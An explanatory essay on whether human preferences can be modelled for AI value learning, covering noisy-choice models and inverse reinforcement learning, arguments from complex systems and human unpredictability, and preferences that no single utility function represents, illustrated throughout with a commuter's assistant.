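# Can Human Preferences Be Modelled, and How Much Detail Does Value Learning Need?

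## What it means to say that preferences cannot be modelled

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Value learning is the part of this research that tries to have a machine infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or judgements. Any method of value learning needs a model of the person, which is a description, in a form a computer can use, of how what someone wants connects to what they do or say. A common objection is that human preferences "cannot be modelled". This phrase has several meanings, and an argument that settles one of them may not settle the others.

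A short dispute in 2022 involved several of those meanings. That December, Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, began posting brief opinions (GreaterWrong, 2022), aiming for one a day for 25 days. In a later post he urged readers to stop talking, wherever they could, about "the human's utility function", meaning a single correct rule that gives every outcome a number for how much a person wants it.

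Steiner argued from physics. People consist of atoms, and a collection of atoms has no built-in utility function. Observers assign preferences to people, including themselves, because this is a convenient way to describe them. But observers can model the world in more than one way, so they can assign preferences in more than one way, and no assignment is the correct one. Steiner therefore warned that a researcher who assumes a correct utility function for convenience, perhaps to show that some learning procedure would miss it, can end up designing machines for a problem that nobody has. He thought the real task was closer to learning a process that people can trust, and he wanted researchers to ask how the machine infers values and how people can tell it what they want.

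One commenter disagreed, arguing that a person put in a room with a cat will do something, so the question of what they would do has an answer. Expressing a preference by choosing is also a reaction to a situation, as is answering a philosophical question. If two people disagree about whether candy is worth four dollars, the function that describes them is awkward, but it still exists. There may well be no function of the particular variables that researchers have picked, where a variable is any feature of a situation or a person that a model can take into account. The commenter compared this to biological fitness, which nobody thinks is nonexistent just because some animals do well by being small and others by being large. The commenter wrote that human will is complex, so we should expect to under-model it for a long time, with too few variables or too simple a form, but that this is very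 different from its being unmodellable.

Another commenter objected that the question is about values, and not everything we do reflects our values. People eat meat when they would rather be vegetarian, and smoke when they would rather not. The commenter asked how anyone could tell a bias from a deep intuition by watching behaviour. The defender of under-modelling answered that a value that never affects what someone strives for has no place in a utility function, and that a person who announces B and then takes A has chosen A. The reply was that a future in which people get more of whatever they now strive for, biases included, hardly seems worth working towards. People in the thread were using "utility function" in different ways, and the defender of under-modelling agreed that some work on definitions would probably be useful.

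### The terms, with one example

Suppose Rosa goes to work each morning by bicycle or bus, and an assistant on her phone plans the trip. It can reserve her a seat on the bus or wake her early enough to cycle. To choose well, it has to learn what she wants from a commute.

Rosa's policy specifies whether she would take the bicycle or the bus, or the chance of each, for every combination of weather, hour, tiredness and anything else that affects her choice. It describes her behaviour but not her likes and dislikes. A utility function represents those by giving each outcome a number for how much she wants it, say 10 for arriving dry and on time and 6 for arriving wet and on time. A reward function scores each step of the trip instead, for instance by subtracting one point for every minute in the rain, and the total over the trip takes the place of the utility.

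*Distinctions when discussing utility functions* treats the bare concept of a utility function as very simple, a set of choices with numbers attached, and attributes the trouble to the more specific meanings that people read into it. Some use the term for what a certain person "ultimately" cares about, while others mean only how much people prefer one product to another. These two uses can differ for the smoker in the 2022 thread, since a function that describes the purchase of cigarettes need not describe what the smoker ultimately cares about.

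The assistant can observe that Rosa took the bus, but not her utilities. To infer her utilities from her actions, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their actions, including their mistakes. It might assume that she always takes the option she values more, that she usually does, or that at seven in the morning she gives too much weight to her comfort over the next ten minutes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses such an assumption to search for the reward function that would best account for her actions, so the result depends on the assumption. If Rosa never makes mistakes, then taking the bus on a fine morning means that she preferred the bus that morning. If she tends to stay in bed too long, the same trip is only weak evidence of her preferences.

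The assistant can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is misspecification, where the truth lies outside the set of models that the learner considers. If the assistant considers only rain and travel time, but Rosa takes the bus on Thursdays because a friend rides it, no weighting of rain and travel time describes her. The second is underdetermination, where even complete data fit several different preferences equally well. Another year of commutes would fix neither problem. Adding variables can fix misspecification, but it may not help with underdetermination.

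### A rule for imperfect choosers

The behavioural model that researchers in value learning use most is the noisy-choice rule, or Boltzmann rule, after the physicist whose formula for the states of a gas has the same shape. Economists know it as the logit model. The probability that a person picks option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β·U(*a*)) / [sum of exp(β·U(*b*)) over every available option *b*]

Here U is the utility of an option, exp is the exponential function, and β measures how reliably the person follows their own preferences. When β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option. As β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest utility. When a choice leads to a long series of further steps, the total reward expected to follow replaces U.

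Suppose the bicycle is worth 2 to Rosa this morning and the bus 1, with β = 1. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so she cycles with probability 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. With β = 3 and the same utilities, the probability rises to about 95%. If the bicycle were worth 102 and the bus 101, with β = 1, she would still cycle about 73% of the time, because only the difference between the two utilities matters.

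Now run it backwards, as IRL does. The assistant has recorded 100 mornings, on 73 of which Rosa cycled. For two options the rule rearranges to

β × (U(bicycle) − U(bus)) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1

and the assistant infers that the bicycle is worth about one unit more than the bus. It could equally be two units more with β at one half, because the choices reveal only the product. Analysts usually fix β by convention and move on.

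Suppose, though, that half of those mornings were wet, and that Rosa cycled on 48 of the 50 dry ones and 25 of the 50 wet ones. If the assistant's model included rain, it would find a gap of about 3.2 units on dry mornings and none on wet ones. If the model left rain out, it would find a constant, mild preference for the bicycle, which doesn't describe her on either dry or wet mornings. It would still predict the correct total of 73 trips in 100, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

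The rule also implies that a person who smokes on nine days out of ten prefers smoking, which is one side of the dispute over smoking. It allows for mistakes, but only ones that become rarer as the stakes rise, and whenever β is positive the better option is always more likely to be chosen. At β = 1, the smoker's preference for smoking comes out as ln 9, or about 2.2 units. The rule therefore cannot represent this smoker as someone who wishes to stop. Representing that smoker requires a different behavioural model, with a different account of which actions count as mistakes.

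### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who holds that preferences cannot be modelled may mean any of these:

- No function from situations to choices exists.
- Such a function exists, but no usable model approximates it.
- A model can capture people's choices, but the choices do not fix their preferences.
- A model can approximate people's preferences, but the errors that remain do great harm.

To show that no function exists, someone would have to find a person who chooses differently in situations that are identical, including the person's memory, body and surroundings. The choices would also have to lack stable probabilities, because a function can return probabilities, as the Boltzmann rule does. Everyday inconsistency doesn't meet this standard. If Rosa cycles on one wet Tuesday and takes the bus on the next, she may have slept badly, and a function can include sleep as a variable. The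 argument about the cat, which rests on behaviour having physical causes, applies to this claim but not to the other three.

Whether preferences can be modelled also depends on which inputs the function may take. Another participant in the 2022 thread argued that people's preferences are not entirely in their heads, because surroundings shape how a person decides, and that preferences therefore may not stay the same when a person moves to a new environment. If that is right, there may be no function of the person alone, but there could still be one that also takes their surroundings and history as inputs.

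A function can exist even if nobody can write it down, learn it from data they could collect, or compute it in time to be useful. The defender of under-modelling allowed for this, and noted that a function with hundreds of terms is very different from one with billions. One model's failure would prove little, because a model that only lacks a few variables fails in the same way. It would be better evidence if researchers kept adding variables, data and computing power, and their predictions stopped improving well below the noise ceiling. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach, given that people answer the same question differently at different times. A proof that learning the function takes more data than anyone could collect would also be better evidence.

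A sufficient set of variables would be evidence against the claim. A set is sufficient for a stated purpose if knowing anything more would make no difference to that purpose. The commenter supposed that such a set exists for every purpose we might have. Which variables suffice depends on the purpose. The weather and the hour of the alarm may be enough for the assistant to reserve a seat, but not nearly enough for it to advise Rosa on whether to move closer to her office.

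One can also deny that choices determine preferences. Proving this would require two different sets of preferences, each with its own behavioural model, that lead to the same choices in every possible situation but call for different help. Suppose Rosa takes the bus four mornings in five. She may like the bus, or she may prefer to cycle but often fail to get up in time. If both explanations give the same forecast for every future morning, no record of her trips can show which is right. Yet an assistant should reserve her a seat if she likes the bus and wake her earlier if she would rather cycle. There is a mathematical proof that rival explanations of this kind exist for any policy.

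The condition about different help excludes trivial cases, which are easy to construct. A comment under *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes how any model of an agent can be turned into a utility maximiser by assigning utility 1 to the action it will take at each step and 0 to every other action. This utility function fits any agent perfectly but gives no information about what the agent wants. The post grants that some enormously complex utility function could model a person's preferences, but objects that infinitely many other methods could too, and that the choice among them has to depend on which is most useful. Steiner's objection is similar. A reply in his thread argued that physical laws predict people just as they predict electrons, but nobody wants an AI to learn that people really want to follow the laws of physics.

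The commenter who raised smoking also mentioned a stronger version, that a person's values might stay undefined even after the person has thought them through under ideal conditions. Showing this would require an example of someone who would reach different final values if the procedure of reflection changed slightly, with no reason to prefer one procedure to another.

People who make the claim about harm concede the most. They accept that the learner has the preferences nearly right, and think the danger lies in what a machine then does with them. The learned function is a proxy, which the machine optimises in place of what people value. To confirm the claim, a researcher would take a proxy that agrees closely with someone's preferences in ordinary cases, let a machine optimise it hard, and find that the person ends up much worse off, by their own judgement, than if the machine had optimised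 it less. Rosa's assistant, whose only variables are rain and minutes, may rank her usual trips almost exactly as she would. If it also sets her working hours, it may send her out at half past four in the morning, when the roads are empty, because it has no variable for sleep. That omission did no harm when the assistant was only choosing between bicycle and bus at eight. The participant who wrote about surroundings expected even a well-aligned machine to have good proxies only over some range of situations, with other possibilities always remaining outside that range.

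Such a test requires measuring the damage against the person's real preferences, which nobody has access to. Experimenters can invent a set of preferences, hide it from the learner and score the outcome exactly, but then they are studying an artificial person. Or they can ask real people afterwards how they like the result, in which case they must decide how far to trust the answers.

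## Whether human behaviour can be modelled at all

The commenter who defended under-modelling in 2022 had a longer argument behind the remark about the cat:

1. At some level of physical description, the state of a person and their surroundings is enough to fix what the person does next.
2. All other descriptions of a person, whether in terms of chemistry, feelings or philosophy, rest on that level, even where nobody knows how.
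3. So every question about how a person would react to a situation has an answer.
4. Choices and statements about one's values are reactions too, so if they express preferences, questions about preferences have answers.

Few people dispute the first premise, that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Even Landgrebe and Smith assume it, though they argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can model the human brain.

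The second premise supports less than it seems to. If feelings depend on physics, Rosa can't feel different without being physically different. But two mornings may match in the weather, the hour and everything Rosa could report about her mood, and still differ in some physical detail that leads her to take the bus on one and cycle on the other. A model that used only weather and mood could at best give the right probability of each choice.

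The third step also has a complication. "A room with a cat" covers an enormous number of physical situations, which differ in the cat, in what the person had for lunch, and in whether a cat once scratched them. The argument gives an answer for each situation, but the question people normally ask can only be answered with a proportion, which depends on how often each situation comes up. Rosa's assistant can get those frequencies from her ordinary mornings. If someone asks what she would do in a city she has never visited, it is much less clear which situations to count.

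### Chance, and a table too long to write

The commenter set quantum physics aside as probably unimportant here, but the argument doesn't need that assumption if the function may return probabilities. Suppose Rosa lets a Geiger counter choose between two equally likely ways to travel. On the standard view of quantum theory, nothing in the world beforehand fixes when an atom will decay, so nobody can do better than guess which one she will take. A model that gives each option a probability of one half is still correct and complete. If she uses the counter one morning in five, and her assistant can predict the other four perfectly, it can expect to be right at most 90% of the time. Her behaviour can still be modelled, though chance limits how accurate the predictions can be.

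A more serious problem is that a function can exist without anyone being able to write it down. The crudest way to write down Rosa's policy is a lookup table, with one row for each situation and the choice she makes in it. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a morning, the table has 2^30 rows, or just over a billion. Rosa lives through only about 29,000 mornings in 80 years, so almost every row would stay blank. With 300 features, the table would have about 10^90 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

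Modellers can avoid the table only if behaviour is regular. If each of the 30 features always changed the difference in utility between bus and bicycle by the same amount, 31 numbers, one for each feature and one for the starting value, would be enough to fill in all billion rows. People may or may not be that regular. The argument from physics shows only that the function exists, which the commenter agreed was not a weighty point by itself.

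Some functions cannot be calculated by any computer program, however long it runs. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, since no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Human choices are probably computable. If a person can meet and tell apart only finitely many situations in a lifetime, a program could in principle store a table of what they would choose in each one. The obstacles are the length of the table and the shortage of data to fill it.

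### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as intelligent as a human being, is impossible. In their view, the only way to build AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts their behaviour. They say nobody can build such a model because the brain and nervous system form a complex system, and complex systems can't be modelled this way.

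Value learning needs a model of human behaviour, even though it doesn't need AGI, so the earlier steps of Landgrebe and Smith's argument count against it too. They also apply the argument directly to ethics, which they think no neural network can model because nobody can collect representative training samples.

They distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if today's technology can't do it, and physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. It is mathematically impossible if it requires solving a mathematical problem that no better data, hardware or ingenuity could solve. They mostly mean mathematical impossibility, and their examples are the halting problem and an exact formula for the motion of many bodies under gravity. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

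"Complex" is a technical term here. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems, several of which bear directly on whether anyone could model a person.

A complex system has no fixed set of variables. New elements enter it, old ones leave, and an element can change its function. When Rosa has a child, the opening hours of a nursery begin to affect her commute. Her assistant had no variable for them, and a year earlier it would not have needed one.

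Complex systems are also sensitive to context, because the boundary between the system and its environment keeps moving and the range of states the system can be in keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith mention a 1951 book in which the psychologist Roger Barker and his colleagues recorded everything a seven-year-old Kansas schoolboy did on one day in April 1949. The book runs to about 450 pages and shows how each of the boy's acts belonged to a particular setting. Software that emulated him would have to deal with all of those settings, and with new ones every day.

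Non-ergodic behaviour is the hardest feature to explain. In an ergodic system, the average over a long time for one member equals the average over many members at one moment. Suppose that on any day half of the people in Rosa's office cycle to work. If they all take turns, a survey on a single day shows how often each of them cycles. If half of them always cycle and the rest never do, the survey still gives 50%, although nobody cycles half the time. An average over one person's past can also mislead. Once Rosa has injured her knee, her long record of cycling does little to predict whether she will cycle next week.

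Keeping a separate record for each person easily fixes the problem in the office example. The knee example has no easy remedy unless the modeller has seen other people injure their knees. Non-ergodic behaviour therefore makes some averages useless, but not necessarily every statistical model.

The other features are chaos, in which small initial differences grow into large ones; a constant supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down; parts that interact differently depending on what they are; and all four physical forces acting at once. Simon doubts that the brain has all seven. Researchers disagree, for instance, about how much chaos a healthy brain has.

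### From "no exact model" to "no useful model"

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can have "synoptic and adequate" models of complex systems, meaning models good enough for engineers to build machines that emulate intelligence. Simon takes this to mean predictions accurate enough for the task at hand. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith in practice use "adequate" to mean "perfect".

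Much depends on what counts as an adequate model. If a model only has to be accurate enough for its task, then anyone who claims that adequate models are impossible has to show this for each task, and booking a bus seat is a very different task from replacing a brain. If a model has to be perfect, Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that there are no adequate ones, but most uses of models don't require perfection.

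Landgrebe and Smith try to rule out useful approximations as well as exact models. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they write that even an approximation of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". The weather is a good test of this claim.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so errors in a forecast grow roughly exponentially at first. Suppose the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error is about a thousand times its original size. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. Halving the original error would gain only two more days, so a forecast for a particular Saturday three months away is hopeless. But tomorrow's forecast is good, and tomorrow the forecasters will take new measurements and start again. Exponential error growth limits how far ahead a model can predict, but the model can be very useful within that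 limit. Rosa's assistant similarly needs to predict only the next trip, and will then see what she does.

It can also be possible to predict general patterns of behaviour without predicting single actions, as with climate. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Lisbon on 3 March 2031, but January there is usually wetter than July. Likewise, the assistant can't predict what Rosa will do on a particular morning next winter, but it may have good reason to think she will cycle less that season than in June.

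In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith also reject the idea that anyone can reliably predict the climate for the next 100 years. They argue that models depend on regularities, that most systems don't behave regularly, and that mathematics will only ever give us predictive models of "small portions of reality".

Their doubts are more justified when a system moves outside the range of past observations. Climate scientists can then rely on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, which hold even for atmospheres nobody has observed. A psychologist predicting how people will live with a completely new technology has much less to rely on. So a model of Rosa's habits may work well for years and then fail when her life changes a great deal. This limits value learning, but much less than if human behaviour could not be modelled at all.

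One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples also counts against the step. Exact formulas for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity are generally unavailable, yet space agencies navigate spacecraft around the solar system. Simon cites two recent NASA missions, DART, which deliberately hit an asteroid, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample from one, as evidence that people who really need a good enough approximation can often find one. Landgrebe and Smith also allow exceptions in biology, including models of some features of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act in the body, even though they count living organisms as complex systems.

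### What the critics add

People face the same complex world as machines. Simon says that people deal with hurricanes and stock market crashes by using rough and often mistaken approximations, and that computer models of hurricanes are among the best of these. If such approximations are enough for people to cope, a machine doesn't need anything better, and if they aren't, it is unfair to demand that a machine cope when people don't.

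Rapaport adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that anyone who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. This is a good answer to the demand for completeness, though it leaves open which things a model can safely ignore.

Rapaport's main objection concerns the word "cannot". Landgrebe and Smith claim that a model of complex systems is logically impossible, but he finds evidence only that nobody now knows how to build one. We can prove that no program solves the halting problem by assuming that one does and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof, and when they sum up they often write that no "known" or "existing" mathematics will do. The lookup table supports Rapaport, because if the number of situations is finite, human choices can't be uncomputable in the way the halting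 problem is.

He also finds the argument nearly circular. Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems partly as systems that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. Calling the brain complex therefore already assumes that nobody can model it that well, so they can't use its complexity as a separate reason. The complex systems textbook they rely on most, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, takes the opposite view and describes such systems as algorithmic.

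Landgrebe and Smith expected the objection that someone may invent better mathematics. They answered that this would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Feynman and Heisenberg had concluded such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that before Newton and Leibniz people could have said much the same about calculus.

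Saba's (2022) review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which shares the book's title, is more sympathetic. He thinks the book may make the strongest case yet against human-level AI, and he accepts that no known mathematics describes the mind. But he thinks "never" is a very long time, and he argues that engineers can build things they can't model. For example, a program written in LISP can rewrite itself as it runs. No general method can predict what such programs will do, but an ordinary computer can run them.

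That is a good reply for people who want to build AGI, but it doesn't help much with value learning. An engineer who can't predict what a program will do can run a second copy and watch it, but nobody can copy Rosa to find out whether she would enjoy living nearer her office.

The same is true of another of Simon's replies, which distinguishes copying a particular system from producing a new one of the same type. Meteorologists may be unable to predict to the minute when a certain hurricane will reach land, yet still be able to simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who wants to build AGI needs only to produce a new intelligent system, whereas an assistant for Rosa has to learn what Rosa in particular wants. But the assistant needs to learn only enough about her to handle the decisions she leaves to it, which doesn't require copying her whole brain. Landgrebe and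 Smith haven't shown that this is impossible.

### The claims about language

The book's clearest forecasts concern conversation. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that machines will never master language. Every conversation is different, and what someone says depends on everything said before, so they think there is no stable pattern from which to draw training examples. Rapaport quotes their claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation taken as a whole. They expected machines to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

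The first edition appeared in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. In July 2023 Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did give responses of that kind, although he thought it understood nothing it produced. The chat systems of 2025 and 2026 hold long conversations on subjects nobody chose in advance, keep track of what the user wrote many turns earlier, and can usually explain a pun. They still make mistakes, some serious, but engineers did collect enough text to train them, and the forecast about data now looks wrong.

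The publisher says the core argument of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* "remains the same" in the second edition (2025). The new edition adds a chapter on the status of physics and keeps the one on why machines will not master human language. Someone can still defend that chapter's title by saying, as Rapaport does about ChatGPT, that fluent machines don't understand. But that defence is about what goes on inside the machine, and the forecast about appropriate responses was about its output.

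The success of these systems is also evidence that human language is regular enough to model. Engineers train a language model largely by having it predict the next piece of text in things people wrote. If human language were as irregular as Landgrebe and Smith believed, this training should have produced very little. Conversations that differ in every detail still have a great deal in common, and a model with enough parameters can learn these shared patterns from examples. The model can't predict exactly what a particular person will write next, but it can be useful without doing so. Experimenters can measure how far people's choices are predictable in the same way.

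### People who want to be unpredictable

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives an older argument against prediction that does not depend on the complexity of the brain. The argument concerns people who want to prove a prediction wrong. Scriven also noted that a prediction can affect behaviour even if nobody announces it. When an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record, the driver can infer that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully.

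Scriven's argument requires three conditions. First, the person must choose rationally among at least two options and be able to take any of them. Second, surprising the predictor must be worth more to the person than the largest difference in value between the options. Third, the person must know all the information the predictor uses and have time to work out what follows from it before choosing.

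Suppose cycling is worth 2 to Rosa and taking the bus is worth 1, and she gains an extra 1.5 whenever she does what the predictor did not expect. If the predictor expects her to cycle, cycling is worth 2 and the bus 2.5, so she takes the bus. If the predictor expects her to take the bus, the bus is worth 1 and cycling 3.5, so she cycles. With a bonus of only 0.5, she would cycle in either case, and a prediction that she will cycle would be correct.

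Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that Rosa will take the bus. Rosa has the same information, so she draws the same conclusion and cycles instead, which contradicts the supposition. A contradiction also follows if the information correctly implies that she will cycle, so it either contains a mistake or implies nothing about which she will choose. Scriven took this to be stronger than the familiar point that announcing a prediction can spoil it. A predictor can avoid that problem by keeping the prediction secret, but here the information doesn't imply a correct prediction.

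Reversing its answer doesn't help the predictor, because Rosa can repeat the whole calculation, including the reversal, and do the opposite of the final prediction.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and Rosa have time to finish their calculations. Without enough time, the predictor's failure would show only that this predictor was too slow, and Rosa wouldn't know which prediction to defy. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both can finish.

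Suppose that, to succeed, each of them needs one more step of calculation than the other has available. If Rosa can do 1,000 steps before she leaves, a predictor with 1,001 steps will finish and she will not, so the prediction comes true. If she can do 1,002 steps, she beats that predictor. Whatever number of steps Rosa has, some possible predictor can predict her, even though a Rosa with more steps could escape that predictor. So it doesn't follow that there could be a person whom no possible predictor could predict, which is what Scriven wanted to show.

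He could have replied that Rosa may calculate for as long as she likes. But then the predictor may too, and if each needs to outlast the other, neither will ever finish. Lewis and Richardson were willing to let Rosa calculate up to any finite limit, but not endlessly.

Their objection seems right to the extent that Scriven claimed unpredictability in principle. But any particular predictor may still meet someone it can't predict, and announcing some predictions makes them false. Rosa can defy an announced prediction without calculating anything, because the predictor has told her what it is. Similarly, a computer program that receives the prediction "bus" or "bicycle" and returns the other word will falsify every prediction it is given. Yet that description is a complete model of the program, so we can know exactly how it behaves even though nobody can give it a correct prediction of what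 it will do.

Predictions about groups are often safer. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate forecast by allowing for its effect on voters. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, and would lose a fifth of a point for every point the forecast rises above 50%. A forecast of about 58.3% would then be correct. Scriven replied that this can fail if voters react sharply at the halfway mark. If the candidate gets 47% whenever the forecast is a win and 52% otherwise, every published forecast will be wrong about the winner.

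In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács uses the paradox of predictability to argue against scientific determinism itself. Scriven gave up only the idea that determinism makes everything predictable in advance, and still thought that every such choice could have an exact explanation afterwards.

Even if we accept everything Scriven claimed, his argument rules out only predictions of the exact option someone will take, made from information that person also has, when the person cares more about defying the predictor than about the choice itself. This may describe a poker player deciding whether to bluff or a general facing an enemy, but not someone who doesn't know or care about the predictor. The argument also doesn't rule out vaguer predictions, such as that a person with ten options will not take the tenth. Scriven himself concluded that psychologists would gain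 more from knowing what a person might do than from looking for exact laws.

Rosa usually has no reason to defy an assistant that is trying to help her. If she comes to resent being told each morning that she will take the bus, the assistant can stop telling her. It can also reserve her seat on the bus, wake her early enough to cycle instead, and let her choose.

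## Preferences that no single utility function represents

Even someone who could predict everything Rosa does might be unable to describe her preferences with a utility function, because one exists only if the preferences meet certain conditions. When they don't, a different kind of model may still describe them.

A utility function represents Rosa's preferences if it gives one option a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it, and the same number exactly when she is indifferent between them. Her preferences must therefore be complete and transitive, terms that the psychologist Paul Slovic defines in a footnote to *The Construction of Preference*. They are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. A utility function also requires that if she is indifferent between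 x and y and between y and z, she is indifferent between x and z. Any two numbers can be compared, and "greater than" and "equal to" are both transitive, so no utility function can represent preferences that violate these conditions.

If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity (of indifference as well as preference) are also enough to guarantee a utility function. We can score each option by counting the options, itself included, that Rosa likes no better than it. If she prefers the bicycle to the bus and the bus to walking, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. These scores only rank the options. We need the further conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s to weigh risks with them.

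Transitivity can fail when people ignore small differences. Suppose a coach company sells front seats for £5.00, middle seats for £4.40 and back seats for £3.80. Given two seats, Rosa prefers the cheaper one if it saves her at least a pound. Otherwise she ignores the price and prefers the one further forward. She therefore prefers the front to the middle and the middle to the back, but the back to the front, because it saves her £1.20. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give each seat a single number. Yet the two rules model her preferences and predict her choice from any pair of seats. They don't determine which seat is best for her when all three are available, since whichever she takes, she would prefer another.

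### When one thing always comes first

If options vary continuously, as risk and travel time do, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function can represent the preferences. Suppose Rosa compares routes by their risk of injury, and considers travel time only if the risks are exactly equal. Such preferences are lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

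Rosa's preferences are complete and transitive, but they aren't continuous. Continuity requires that if she prefers every route in a series to route B, and the series approaches route A, then she doesn't prefer B to A. Suppose B takes 20 minutes and has a risk of 5 in a million. Rosa prefers a 40-minute route to B if its risk is 4.9 in a million, or 4.99, or 4.999, and so on. These routes approach route A, which takes 40 minutes and has a risk of exactly 5 in a million, but she prefers B to A.

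The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over quantities like these always have a utility function. He also showed that lexicographic preferences have none. A utility function for Rosa would give the 20-minute route a higher number than the 40-minute route at each level of risk, with a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of risk couldn't overlap, because Rosa prefers every safer route to every riskier one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. But the levels of risk form a continuous range, which has more points than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

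In practice this hardly matters. If Rosa's phone records risk in whole millionths and time in whole minutes, and every trip takes less than 1,000 minutes, then the formula −1,000 × risk − minutes ranks the routes exactly as she does. The phone could also store two numbers for each route and compare them in order. Besides, probably no one has such preferences. Rosa would have to accept any delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and most people who say safety comes first don't mean that.

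### Options that are hard to compare

Incomplete preferences are a more serious problem. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, examines the small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974. She asks us to imagine a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that the first premise is as plausible as possible:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
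2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the original legal career is not better than the philosophical one, not worse, and not equally good.

The conclusion follows because if the two careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the career with the extra $1,000 would be the better one. Chang's version is about which career is better, but de Sousa's was about preference and indifference, so it applies directly to utility functions. Someone who prefers neither career, and still prefers neither after the raise, was not indifferent between the original two.

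One reply is that we don't know how the careers compare. One may be better, or they may be equally good, and anyone who accepts premises 1 and 3 is mistaking uncertainty for a fact about the careers. Chang answers with an example in which you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Ignorance seems unlikely to explain this, since the question is only how the drinks taste to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee might fade while you drink the tea, so Chang offers another example, in which you compare two dresses that are both in front of you.

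A sceptic could accept this about drinks and dresses but not about careers. Chang therefore imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who calls it a mistake should explain why careful people make it so often. This example is less convincing than the tea example, because a committee could miss a small difference in talent however carefully it looked.

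Another reply, which Chang associates with John Broome, is that "better" is vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and similarly it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. In that case premises 1 and 3 aren't strictly true. A more abstract version of the argument is open to this reply. In it, a legal career pays so badly that it is worse than the philosophical one, and the salary rises a dollar at a time until the legal career is better. If a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one, then at some salary the legal career must be neither. The careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make the legal career worse and 50 cents more would make it better, and those two salaries are only a dollar apart. The premise about the dollar looks a lot like the premise that one hair can't make a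 bald man hairy, which leads to absurdity when applied repeatedly. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness in this way.

Value learning can proceed before philosophers settle this. If the problem is ignorance, Rosa may have a complete ranking that she can't report. If it is vagueness, several rankings are equally good ways to make her preferences precise. If it is real incomparability, some pairs of options have no ranking. In the last two cases, a set of utility functions would describe her preferences better than a single one, which would add detail they don't contain.

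Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that incomplete preferences can have a utility function that agrees with every preference the person does have. But that function also ranks the pairs the person doesn't rank. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can avoid this, given standard conditions on preferences between gambles. The person finds gamble *p* at least as good as gamble *q* exactly when

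expected U(*p*) ≥ expected U(*q*) for every U in the set.

Suppose that moving to a flat near her office would save Rosa 40 minutes a day and cost her £200 more a month. Her set contains a utility function for every value from £3 to £8 a month per daily minute saved. The time saved is therefore worth between £120 and £320 a month, so the move leaves her anywhere from £80 worse off to £120 better off. Some functions rank moving above staying and others rank it below, so she has no preference. If the landlord takes £10 off the rent, every function ranks the new offer above the old one, but moving still leaves her anywhere from £70 worse off to £130 better off. She prefers the new offer to the old one but still doesn't prefer it to staying, just as in Chang's argument. If the landlord takes off more than £80, every function ranks moving above staying.

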